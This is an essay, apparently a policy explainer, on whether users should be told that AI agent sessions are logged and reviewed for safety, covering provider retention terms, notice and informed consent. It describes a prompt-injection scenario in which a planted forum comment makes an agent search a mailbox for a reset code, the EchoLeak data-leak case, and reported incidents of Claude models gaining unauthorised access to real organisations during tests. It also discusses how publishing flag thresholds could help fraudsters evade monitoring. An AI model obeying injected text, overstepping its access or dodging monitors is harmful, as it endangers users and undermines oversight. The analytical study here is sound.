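# Should users be told when an AI agent's actions are logged for safety review?

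## What is recorded when an AI agent works, and who reads it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a browser, an email account or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Providers, the companies that run agents or the AI models inside them, record what each agent does. Software scans the records for signs of misuse and malfunction, and sometimes an employee reads one. Users rarely see this happen, and how much providers should tell them is an open question. People have an obvious interest in knowing who may read their correspondence. But explaining how the scanning works could help fraudsters avoid detection, and some honest customers may give up lawful tasks once they know that somebody could be looking.

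Definitions of an agent differ in wording more than in substance. In *Minding Mindful Machines*, Berrick (2025) collected six of them for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection. In most, a person sets the goal and the system works out how to reach it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add that the system does so with limited human input. Needing little human input is an agent's selling point, and it is also why records matter. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when the user stops watching each step, the work of checking moves into the permissions, records and stopping points that surround the agent.

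### A gym subscription

Suppose a user asks her agent to cancel her gym subscription and tells it the details are in her email. The agent searches her mailbox and finds the gym's receipts. It also opens a message from her sister, who shares the subscription and writes that a knee operation will keep her away until spring. The agent goes to the gym's website in a browser that runs on the AI provider's computers. It pauses at the login page, and the user types her password into a secure form. The agent clicks through the account pages, asks her to confirm, cancels the subscription, and reports back in two sentences.

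The case is invented, but it involves a real product. According to OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent can use a connected email account together with websites where the user signs in. The model cannot see the user's password. The login stays active for later tasks until it expires, and the agent should ask before any step that is hard to undo.

The user gets two sentences, but the agent log, the stored record of the session, can be far longer. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write that investigators need a log of all inputs and outputs of both the model and the software around it to work out why an agent caused harm. Providers may store less. A complete log for the gym subscription would look roughly like this.

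| Kind of entry | In the example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The user's request, and the standing instructions that the provider gives the model |
| Outside content | The gym's receipts, the sister's message, the text of the gym's web pages |
| Reasoning trace | The model's written working, such as how it chose between two membership numbers |
| Actions | The mailbox search, the page visits, the clicks, the cancellation |
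| Screenshots | The account page, with a home address and part of a card number |
| Output of surrounding software | The permission check for the gym's website, the result of a content filter |
| Metadata | Times, session identifier, location |
| Final output | The two-sentence report |

Some agents' records include screenshots because the agents use them to navigate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, explains that the agent used screenshots of its browser window to see pages and decide where to click. It took none while the user controlled the browser, so it did not capture passwords the user typed then. Screenshots could still capture the page that opened after the login, and Berrick points out that even a screenshot taken to fill a shopping cart can be enough to infer intimate details of someone's life. For metadata, OpenAI's European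 privacy policy lists the user's IP address, the device type, the features used and the people the user interacts with.

Chat logs are a poor guide to agent logs. A chat log mostly holds what a person typed or uploaded and what the model wrote back, so that person has already seen nearly all of it. Much of an agent log is material that the user did not write and may never have read. Our user, for example, may have forgotten that her sister's message existed. Agent logs can also be much longer. Kirgis and colleagues describe sessions that run from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with several agents working in parallel. Agent logs also record actions, such as the ending of a subscription at a certain minute, after a certain click, on a certain person's instruction, where a chat log might show only that somebody asked how to leave a gym.

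Even a full log is imperfect evidence. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's reasoning trace does not always match the process that produced its action. They also note that browser snapshots can miss what happened in an earlier session, such as whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy.

### From action to deletion

In safety review, software or people examine agent logs to find misuse by users or harmful behaviour by the agent.

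While looking for the gym's cancellation rules, the agent opens a public forum. Someone has planted a comment there telling any AI agent that reads it to find a password reset code in the mailbox and paste it into a form on another site. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent describes nearly the same case, with a restaurant booking instead of the gym. The agent obeys and searches the mailbox for a reset code. The system logs this action with the time, the search terms, the messages returned and any reasoning the model wrote down.

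An automated scan then examines the entry, either immediately or later. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan distinguishes these two kinds of oversight. Real-time monitoring can stop an action before it does damage, but it works best when the action plainly breaks a rule, because a person or program has to judge it quickly. Stored logs help reviewers find harm that nobody could recognise at the time. A search for a reset code fits neither case well. It is strange when the agent is cancelling a gym membership, but people do ask agents to fetch such codes, and no sensible rule would forbid it outright.

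If the scan finds the session suspicious enough, it flags the session as needing attention. A flag is a guess by software, and some flags are wrong.

A person may then read what was recorded. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets terms for organisations that previously had zero data retention, meaning the provider kept no prompts or outputs after processing a request. Under these terms, no employee can open a stored conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when it has been flagged, and the system records every access in a log that they cannot alter. OpenAI said authorised staff and contractors could open ChatGPT agent content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or a security incident, which is clearly safety review. They could also open it for three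 reasons that are less clearly safety review: to answer a support request, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models unless the user had opted out.

The reader's response can be modest. In the gym case, the reader would see the forum comment a few lines above the mailbox search, understand that the user had nothing to do with the search, and clear the user of suspicion. The provider might stop the agent and warn the user to change her password. If the log points to deliberate abuse, the provider can suspend the account. Dataconomy reports that when ChatGPT users threaten to physically harm others, OpenAI routes their conversations to a special process that may include human review and referral to the police.

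Deletion comes last. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, when someone deletes an ordinary chat, it disappears from the visible history and is scheduled for permanent removal. OpenAI also notes that disconnecting an app does not automatically delete existing chats, so our user could cut the agent off from her mailbox and still have a stored conversation with her sister's news in it. Anthropic's terms for covered models provide for automatic deletion after a fixed period, except for flagged data and data that the law requires the company to keep. Sessions that software flagged as suspicious, rightly or wrongly, may therefore be kept the longest.

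### What reviewers look for

Providers review logs for at least four different problems, and the user's position is not the same in all of them.

Misuse by the user is the most familiar concern. Our user might tell the agent to forge a doctor's letter so she can avoid the gym's notice period. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports more serious attempts, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks.

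The agent itself can also make mistakes or act without authorisation. It might cancel the sister's membership along with the user's, or carry on after the user told it to stop, a danger that OpenAI names in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Ezell and colleagues cite an agent that changed the system on a user's machine until the computer no longer worked. A failure like that is obvious to the user, but others leave no visible sign. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored test runs for *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. These were security tests run without the usual safeguards, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in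 ordinary customer use, but they show that stored logs can reveal an intrusion that its victims missed.

Outside content, such as a forum comment or a malicious email, can manipulate an agent. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues argue that the public advisories don't give enough detail to establish why the agent complied, and that investigators would need a log of the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the outputs.

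The fourth problem is account theft. Someone who has a user's login for the agent product can tell the agent to search her mailbox, and each instruction will look like hers. Anthropic says the theft of business customers' credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

The user is the suspect in the first case, but in the others she is more likely a victim and has good reason to want to be told. However, one log entry can fit several explanations. A mailbox search for a reset code might come from a planted comment, from a thief who has the user's password, or from a user who has broken into somebody else's mailbox. Telling these apart requires the surrounding entries and sometimes other sessions.

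### Why one session may not be enough

Providers say they keep logs because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Otherwise, software could scan each request and then discard it. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Any single variation may look like a clumsy question, so the attack becomes clear only when the requests are seen together. Anthropic says the same is true of espionage and extortion campaigns. OpenAI makes the same argument about people who coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research.

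Likewise, cancelling one gym subscription is a routine chore, but if four hundred cancellations with the same wording go out from four hundred mailboxes in one night, someone is probably using a list of stolen passwords. No single session would reveal this.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and the prompt-variation example is hard to answer. But neither company's announcement includes an estimate of how much misuse only a longer record can catch. The argument also doesn't establish how detailed the record must be. Chan, who favours logging, warns that the data can reveal a great deal about users and invite excessive surveillance, and suggests that in some cases it may be enough to record that an agent used a tool, without the contents. For our user, such a log would show only that the agent used the mailbox, the gym website, the forum and then the mailbox again. It would leave out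 her sister's operation, but also the planted comment, which is the evidence that the user was innocent. The argument also leaves open whether the provider must hold the log, since both companies are now building systems that let the customer store it.

### Training data and the user's own history

Two other uses of the same material are easy to confuse with safety review. One is training, in which a provider uses people's data to improve its models. Users can often opt out of this, but they may not realize that people can still read their sessions for other reasons. OpenAI's opt-out for ChatGPT agent covered only the last of the four reasons for access. OpenAI also does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps such as Gmail, except for data that ends up in ChatGPT's response. It therefore could not train those models on the sister's operation if the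 agent only read about it, but could if the agent mentioned it in its report.

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause of Anthropic's privacy policy under which the company uses conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models, even when the user has opted out of training. The stated aims are to better detect harmful content, enforce the company's policies and conduct safety research.

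The activity history that a user can open herself can also be mistaken for a safety log. ChatGPT agent kept chats, browsing history and screenshots in the user's conversation history until she deleted them, so she could check much of what the agent had done. But such a history is not the whole log, and it may not show whether a scan flagged the session or whether anyone read it. Some histories have nothing to do with safety review. Notebookcheck describes OpenAI's Computer History, which records clicks, typing and switches between apps on a Mac if the user turns it on, so that ChatGPT can use them later.

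### The people in the log

Suppose the user cancels the gym through an agent that her employer pays for, instead of through her own account. The employer is then the customer organisation, which buys the agent and gives its staff access, and she uses it under a contract that she did not sign. The agent may also have access to more. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists files, connected apps and the context of channels in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The employer is now a second potential reader, though what it can see depends on the product. With ChatGPT agent, the export of records for company compliance teams included the conversation but left out individual agent actions. Anthropic's newer system for businesses sends flags straight to the customer, whose own staff then investigate, so a colleague could end up seeing the employee's gym cancellation.

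The sister and a gym employee who signed one of the emails are bystanders, people whose data the agent handles but who have no agreement with the provider. Neither chose the agent or can change its settings. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an operator may hold a complete technical record of an action while the person it affected has no notice, no reference number for it and no way to get it corrected. They audited 63 public papers and documents on agents, chosen for their detail. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what agents do, and one clearly showed a way to challenge an action.

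### Four things a provider can disclose

"Telling users" can mean four different things.

*Notice of existence* tells users that the provider records what their agents do and reviews the records for safety. Without at least this notice, the monitoring is covert. Our user would learn from it that her agent's actions are logged, but not that the log includes her sister's message.

*Notice of scope* covers what the provider records, how long it keeps the records, who may read them and what may happen as a result. A user who receives this notice learns that the log includes emails the agent opens and pictures of the pages it visits, that approved staff may read them after a flag, and that she could lose her account. If the agent needs a membership number from her email, she might look it up herself and paste it in instead of connecting her mailbox.

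*Notice of method* also tells users which signals, rules or thresholds cause a flag. For example, users might be told that an agent will be flagged if it searches for reset codes during an unrelated task or makes more than twenty cancellations in a day. An honest user could use this information to avoid a false alarm, but the thief with four hundred mailboxes would use it to keep cancellations within the limit and avoid being flagged.

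*Notice of a case* is a message to a user about their session. For example, the provider might tell a user that its system flagged Tuesday's gym cancellation, that a reviewer read the log, and that she should change her password. The provider may send the message immediately or wait until an investigation ends, in which case it is delayed notice.

A provider need not take these in order. It can write to our user about Tuesday while keeping every threshold secret, or publish a thorough account of its scope and never tell anyone about a flag. It must also decide whom to tell. Under a work account, the provider may notify only the employer, who then decides whether to tell the employee. The sister has no account, so the provider has nowhere to send her a notice.

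## What do providers tell users today?

Our gym user has an account, so a provider can at least contact her. How much she learns about her agent's log depends on which product she chose and how many help pages she reads. OpenAI and Anthropic both have help pages that list retention periods she could plan around. On those pages, neither company explains in any detail what triggers a flag or promises to tell a user about one.

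### Two help pages compared

OpenAI's page covers ChatGPT agent, which the company has since withdrawn. By August 2026 OpenAI had added a line directing people to ChatGPT Work, a newer product for long tasks, but it had not changed the data terms it published in June, when the agent was still available. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as of July 2026, covers the Claude plans for individuals. It also covers Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, when someone uses it through one of those plans.

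| | OpenAI's page on ChatGPT agent | Anthropic's page on Claude apps and Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the company keeps | Chats, browsing history, screenshots | Chats and coding sessions, described as "inputs and outputs" |
| After the user deletes a session | Deletion from its systems within 90 days | Removal from the visible history at once, deletion from back-end storage within 30 days |
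| If software flags the session | No separate period | Inputs and outputs for up to 2 years, classification scores for up to 7 |
| Who may read it | Authorised staff and contractors, for four reasons | Not covered |
| What triggers a flag | Not covered, apart from a mention of "prompt injection monitoring" | An apparent violation of the usage policy, with no further detail |
| Whether the user hears of a flag or a reading | Not covered | Not covered |

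OpenAI tells users more about what the log contains, and Anthropic tells them more about how long it is kept. From OpenAI's page, our user can work out that the company holds a picture of her gym account and that a contractor might see it if she asks for support. But she can't tell whether deleting the session would still remove it within 90 days if software had flagged it. From Anthropic's page, she can work out that a session flagged in December 2026 could be kept until December 2028, and its score until December 2033. But she can't tell whether "inputs" include her sister's message, which the agent opened and she did not.

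The seven-year period applies to classification scores, which are numbers or labels that software gives a session to express how likely it is to break a rule. It is sensible to keep scores longer than text, because a score reveals far less than a mailbox does, and a run of middling scores over several years might expose a persistent fraudster. However, if Anthropic uses both periods in full, it will keep the score for five years after the text is gone, when nobody can go back to the session to check whether the software was right. Both periods apply when the software flags a session, even if no reviewer confirms the violation, and Anthropic doesn't mention a shorter period for users whom a reviewer clears. Our user, whose agent obeyed a stranger's forum comment, could have a suspicious score on file until 2033.

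Anthropic reserves the right to keep any chat or coding session beyond the published period if the law requires it, to resolve disputes, or "as necessary to combat violations" of its usage policy. It also keeps data associated with feedback for five years. If our user presses the thumbs-down button because the agent was slow, Anthropic may therefore keep her session longer than if software had flagged it for suspected fraud, depending on how much of the session Anthropic counts as associated data.

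Some labels are easy to misunderstand. Anthropic does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude, but its retention page doesn't exempt them from safety flags. Someone who knows "incognito" from web browsers could easily assume more privacy than the page describes.

OpenAI's page is inconsistent about training. In the passage on human access, the company reserves the right to use content to improve its models "unless you have opted out". Further down, it tells Plus and Pro subscribers that it does so "if you've opted in". These statements give opposite answers for anyone who has never changed the setting. The page then explains how to turn training off, which suggests that it is on by default. Anthropic is clearer. If a user allows training, the company may keep her sessions in de-identified form for up to five years. If she later changes her mind, it stops using them for future training but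 can't remove them from models it has already trained.

OpenAI promises that the people who read sessions must need the material for their work and complete privacy training first. It also says it logs each time they open a user's content. But the page doesn't offer users a copy of that log, so users would have to trust that the company keeps these promises.

The placement of these statements also matters. ChatGPT agent interrupted its users fairly often. It paused at logins and before high-impact actions, and on certain sites it required users to watch it work, which OpenAI called "watch mode". These messages all concerned what the agent was about to do. OpenAI describes no similar message telling users that staff can read the record. It puts that information on the help page, under the question "Do humans review my ChatGPT agent content?", where users will find it only if they think to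 look.

OpenAI tells users to connect only the apps a task needs, to avoid prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything", and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. The company presents this advice as protection against manipulation and data leaks. The first two habits also give users some privacy from reviewers, because they keep material out of the agent log.

### Google, Microsoft and the smaller companies

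Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes hundreds of millions of people confiding in chatbots every day about matters such as health symptoms and legal strategies. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, from October 2025, reports on a comparison of privacy policies at six US companies, including Google for Gemini and Microsoft for Copilot. Finding out what these companies do with chats takes patience because every company relied on other documents in addition to its main privacy policy. OpenAI had at least six. All of the companies trained on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Google and Meta also disclosed that they may train on what customers do in their other services.

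The Stanford study focused mainly on training, so it doesn't establish who reads flagged sessions at Google or Microsoft. It does show how, if a provider explains the scope of its logging across half a dozen documents, even a conscientious user may find the retention period in one and miss the exception in another.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the broadest survey of agents in particular, and documents 30 prominent ones as they stood on 31 December 2025. Other projects, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, assess the companies that build the underlying models. The team knew of no comparable framework for agents besides this index and its 2024 edition.

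The team started with 95 candidates and kept those that could pursue a broad goal with little supervision, change things in the outside world, and work for the public without programming. Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents and demonstrations. They ran no experiments, so the Index records what companies disclose without testing whether it is true. A second researcher checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to send corrections, but fewer than a quarter replied. The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common in the eight safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries were blank.

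For 12 of the 30 agents in the Index, Staufer and colleagues found no "usage monitoring", or only a notice when the user reached a limit. This field covers what users can learn about their own usage, not whether providers monitor them. For example, the entry for Claude Code records that users can see how much of the model's context (the amount of text it can take into account at once) they have used, and the entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent records watch mode, in which the user watches the agent. A product could give users detailed usage data and never mention that employees read flagged sessions. None of the Index's 45 fields specifically covers whether the provider scans sessions for misuse or lets people read them, so the Index can't be used to count how many agents give notice of safety review.

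Its figures on what users can see of the agent's work are more helpful. Ten of the 30 agents show a detailed trace of their actions and the model's written reasoning, and another six show a summary of the reasoning without the detailed steps. ChatGPT agent let users switch between a simplified picture of its desktop and a list of its reasoning and actions. Our user could have watched it open her sister's message. A trace like this shows her what there was to record, but it does not replace notice of scope.

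Smaller companies publish less about safety. Staufer and colleagues found information on only one of the eight safety fields for Manus, whose developer is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and only one for OK Computer, the agent in Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Only one of the five agents in the Index from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework. Two native Chinese speakers checked the team's coverage of those frameworks, so a language barrier is less likely to explain the result. The team notes, though, that a company may follow standards without documenting it publicly.

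The eight fields cover matters such as outside testing, containment and rewards for reporting bugs, so these results do not show that Manus or Moonshot logs or reads more than its competitors. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight, but its published entry doesn't mention the two-year and seven-year periods. A company can be unusually open about how it tests an agent while its users know little about what happens to their sessions. Still, I would not expect a company that publishes almost nothing about safety to tell users much about safety review.

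Staufer and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft were among the four companies with the most consistent and extensive safety reporting. But for some of their agents, it is hard to say who the user is. With Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, a business can set up an agent that starts when an email arrives and runs without anyone involved. Someone in the IT department may have read the terms when building the agent. The employee whose inbox triggers it may never open it, in which case she would not see a notice on its start screen.

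Bystanders are in an even weaker position. For 21 of the 30 agents, the team found no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI. Six agents use browser identifiers and internet connections that make their traffic look like an ordinary person's. If an agent emails a gym and an employee replies, the employee may not know that software will read the reply, let alone that a company will store it for safety review.

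### When an employer provides the agent

In workplace products, most of the explanation goes to the employer. OpenAI's overview of workspace agents, current as of 29 April 2026, is for "security, legal, compliance, IT, and business stakeholders". The agents are designed to be shared, and once a team sets one up, it can run on a schedule or work inside Slack. A colleague who posts in a channel where the agent works could add to its log without ever having opened ChatGPT. The people deciding whether to buy the product need the information in the overview, but that colleague has at least as much reason to want it.

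Employers also control much of what happens to the record. In ChatGPT Enterprise, an employee's chats stay in her account until she deletes them, unless her employer sets a retention period for the whole workspace. OpenAI requires that period to be at least 90 days and warns employers that a short one leaves ChatGPT with fewer past chats to draw on. Employers who want ChatGPT to draw on more past chats therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to keep them longer.

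ChatGPT agent was off for Enterprise and Edu users until an administrator turned it on. Administrators could decide which staff had access and which apps the agent could use, and they could ask OpenAI to block particular websites. Their access to records afterwards was more limited, because the compliance export left out the agent's actions and reasoning.

This led to an odd split in who could see what. If our user had cancelled her gym membership through her work account, she could have watched every step on screen, and OpenAI's authorised staff could have opened the screenshots. Her employer's compliance team would have received only her request and the agent's two-sentence report.

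That arrangement protects her sister's privacy from colleagues, and I think most employees would prefer it. But a compliance officer who hears that somebody searched the mailbox for a reset code would not find the planted forum comment in the export, so the employee would have to show it from her own history. If she had already deleted the chat, the screenshots would be gone too.

OpenAI's page explains these controls from the administrator's side and doesn't mention any message telling employees that their conversations go into a compliance export. An employee who reads the page can learn that the export exists, but only her employer can tell her whether it uses the export and what it looks for.

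### Asking the agent

Our user might skip the help pages and ask the agent, before it opens her mailbox, whether anyone is watching. This is the most natural way to find out, but agents are badly placed to answer. The scan may run in separate software after the session ends, so no flag exists yet when she asks, and an employee might open the log weeks later. Unless the provider puts its current policy in the agent's standing instructions or lets the agent look it up, the model has to rely on its training data, and retention terms change more often than that data does.

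OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how each company's models should behave, both call for honesty towards users. An honest agent could not assure a user that nobody will ever read the session. It also could not tell the user that a reviewer is reading it, because it has no way of knowing. Requiring honesty therefore doesn't ensure that users find out whether anyone is reviewing their sessions.

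A good answer would be short. The agent could say that the company records sessions and may review them for safety, that the agent can't see whether this one has been or will be flagged, and that a certain page has the details. The user would then know about the logging and possible review when she is deciding whether to connect her mailbox. The provider would have to keep the page up to date, though. OpenAI's page for ChatGPT agent starts with a notice that the product is no longer available, but a few lines later it lists the plans on which the product is "currently available".

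## Does accepting the terms amount to informed consent?

To use her agent, our user had to create an account and click to accept the provider's terms. If she later objects that somebody read her session, the provider can point to that click. The click is a real agreement, but it rarely amounts to informed consent to logging and safety review. The lack of informed consent doesn't by itself mean the provider did something wrong, because some monitoring may not need consent, though it may still need notice.

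### What consent requires

The most developed account of informed consent comes from medicine. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, list the five elements that bioethicists usually name: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. They also distinguish two meanings of the term. In the first, a person intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her choice. In the second, consent is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. A fifteen-year-old may fully understand and authorise an operation without giving valid consent under the hospital's rules.

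The click satisfies the provider's rules. Whether it also authorises safety review depends on the five elements.

Disclosure has to cover what a reasonable person would need to know to choose. For our user, that includes who may read her session, how long the provider keeps it if it is flagged, and whether the log includes other people's emails. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages answer some of this, but the answers take work to find. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), the study behind Stanford HAI's comparison of six companies, drew on 28 documents.

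Users' understanding of the terms is weaker still. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which many chatbot users misunderstood what opting out of training and deleting data would do. A user who thinks deletion is always final has not understood terms that let the provider keep a flagged session for two years.

The voluntariness condition looks easier to meet. Nobody threatens our user, and she could cancel her gym membership herself. But if every good agent came with logging, she might have no decent alternative to accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a dispute over such "no choice" situations. Some philosophers think that consent is then involuntary. Others reply that this would also rule out a sick person's consent to the only drug that works, and that an offer undermines consent only if it unfairly takes options away.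 An employee whose manager expects her to use the company's agent has a stronger case that her consent is involuntary. In medicine, many hold that a patient's consent to join his own doctor's study is involuntary if he fears worse care for refusing, even if the doctor hasn't threatened him.

Competence is rarely in doubt for adults, although a child can click the same button.

Clicking to accept the terms is weakest as an authorisation. Beauchamp and Faden require the person to understand that she is authorising the thing in question. If a user has never heard that employees read flagged sessions, she has authorised the company only to run an agent for her. Doctors have also confused disclosure with consent. In a 1982 survey of US physicians, only 26 percent mentioned permission or agreement when they explained what informed consent meant.

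Some philosophers set a less demanding standard, on which a patient's consent is still valid if she neglects a fair opportunity to understand a simple explanation. By this standard, clicking "accept" would be valid consent if providers could reasonably expect people to read the terms.

### Unread terms

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about 30 minutes to read and its terms of service about 15. Of the participants, 74 percent chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All participants saw the terms of service. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 percent accepted. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and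 required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 98 percent missed these clauses.

According to PCWorld, the participants were undergraduates in a communication class who believed their university was working with NameDrop. They had reason to trust the site and little to lose, so people may be more careful when they connect a mailbox. But the participants spent only about a twentieth of the time that reading would have taken, and the setting probably doesn't fully explain why. Obar also blames service providers, whose sign-up screens encourage people to agree without reading.

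*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American internet user would need 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. At the time, people spent about 72 minutes a day online. The estimate is based on a typical reading time of ten minutes per policy and about 1,462 different websites visited a year. The number of websites is the least certain input, because McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly figures. Their range for the total is 181 to 304 hours a year.

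McDonald and Cranor reject some companies' conclusion that people who skip privacy policies don't care about privacy. They argue that companies should make their websites' privacy practices quicker to understand. The fair-opportunity view is somewhat persuasive when a person gives an agent access to her whole mailbox but won't spend ten minutes reading its terms, but much less so once she has to spend that time on every service she uses.

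### Shorter and better-timed notices

One remedy is a layered notice, a one-screen summary with a link to the full policy. McDonald, Reeder, Kelley and Cranor (2009) tested several formats on 749 internet users in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*. People answered questions faster with layered notices than with ordinary policies, but less accurately, and no format let them understand companies' practices reliably.

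Changing when a notice appears seems more promising. Balebako, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices*, had people try a quiz app and later asked them what its privacy notice had said. Those who saw the notice while using the app remembered it better than those who saw it in the app store. The same effect may occur with chatbots. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants reported becoming more cautious after using a privacy panel built into a chatbot. One had previously pasted in emails without checking them for private information, and now tried to remove it or replace it with fake details. But they credited the study itself as well as the panel, and their reported habits may differ from what they did later.

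Frequent notices lose their effect. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests agents make before running commands or changing files, and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but in an experiment by Yan that they also cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

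Users would probably read a logging notice shown before every task less often than a permission request, since the notice gives them nothing to decide. They would be more likely to read a two-sentence notice shown when they connect their mailbox and repeated only if the terms change.

Users cannot tell from a notice alone whether it is true. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that runs alongside an agent, compares its handling of data with the privacy policy, and alerts the user to possible violations. The tool could catch an agent that sends the user's address to the wrong website, but it would not show who at the provider later reads the log.

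### Does safety review need consent at all?

A provider could accept all of this and reply that it never needed consent. Banks check accounts for fraud without asking customers' permission. If safety review were optional, the thief with four hundred mailboxes would opt out.

Even medicine doesn't always require full consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of studies that use anonymised health records. The main risk is a security breach, which few patients can assess, so asking each of them may protect nobody. More generally, the need for full consent is greater when the risk is higher, the matter is more private, or the person in charge has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. By this standard, a provider has a good case for scanning sessions without consent if the software keeps only what it flags. The case is weaker if a person reads a user's email,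 and weaker still if that person's employer can also use flagged sessions to improve its products.

Users may be owed notice of safety review even where they shouldn't be able to refuse it. The reason to deny them a veto is that dishonest users would use it, which doesn't justify hiding the review from honest users. A person who knows about the review but can't refuse it can still choose another product, look up the membership number herself, or complain. Similarly, in medical ethics, doctors who test emergency treatments on unconscious patients can't ask for consent first, but they may still have to explain afterwards.

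Users seem to care more about being told than about being asked. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 300 US ChatGPT users 30 scenarios each, in which some organisation received their conversations. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects, including the recipient, the purpose, and whether anyone had asked or informed the user. Participants rated how appropriate each scenario was on a 100-point scale. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the rating by 4.15 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Telling people without asking them lowered it by 0.37 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

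Secrecy lowered ratings by only four points. The average rating was just 37.6, so people were not comfortable even when they were notified. The scenarios also involved outsiders such as hospitals and insurers, and people may feel differently about a provider's own safety staff.

### The argument for telling users

The moral case for telling users about logging has three premises. People have a claim to know who may read records of their affairs. Agent logs are such records. No safety aim overrides that claim when the provider would disclose only that logging and review exist. If these premises are true, providers owe users at least that disclosure.

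A user's claim to know about logging follows from a common idea of privacy. *Beyond Notice and Choice* defines informational privacy as a person's control over when and how other people gather and use facts about her, which she can't have without knowing that they do so. But people seem to have no such claim against most of those who handle their records. A hospital doesn't name the technicians who could open its database, and few patients feel wronged. Patients do know roughly what kinds of people work in a hospital, though, and they would feel wronged if a private detective could read their files. This suggests that people have a narrower claim to know about kinds of readers they wouldn't expect, especially readers who can act against them, as a provider can by suspending an account or calling the police.

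Manson and O'Neill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argue that people don't need to be told about every risk, as long as they can readily get the information if they suspect abuse. By that standard, a provider wouldn't have to explain everything at sign-up. But a user who doesn't know the log exists has no reason to suspect anyone of misusing it.

Agent logs are partly about people, though a provider might object that they record the behaviour of its own software, as an engineer's fault log does. The gym log shows how the model chose between two membership numbers, but it also contains a home address and news of an operation. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. When asked whether they would give a chatbot access to their email in return for more personal answers, they gave an average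 score of 16.6 out of 100. The provider's objection is stronger for the sparse log that Chan suggests for some cases, which records only that the agent used a tool. If an employer pays for a work account, that may affect who should tell the employee about the log, but the log is still partly about her.

The most serious objection to telling users concerns safety. A fraudster who reads the notice could switch to a model on his own computer, which no provider reviews, and investigators sometimes need to watch a suspect without his knowledge. However, a careful fraudster already assumes that large providers keep records, because several of them say so. Only evidence can show how much notices change behavior, but he would learn little from this one. Investigators can also keep a particular inquiry secret after a general notice, just as the police can follow a suspect without his knowledge even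 though everyone knows they sometimes follow people. The objection would succeed if providers could show that many serious attackers act only because they think nobody keeps a log. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly describe their logging and review, so they can hardly believe this.

The argument may justify more than notice of existence. If a user has a claim to know *who* may read her records, the provider owes her part of the notice of scope as well, and "we review sessions for safety" is not enough. Disclosing that contractors as well as employees may read a session seems unlikely to help a fraudster.

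### Contextual integrity and Solove's criticism

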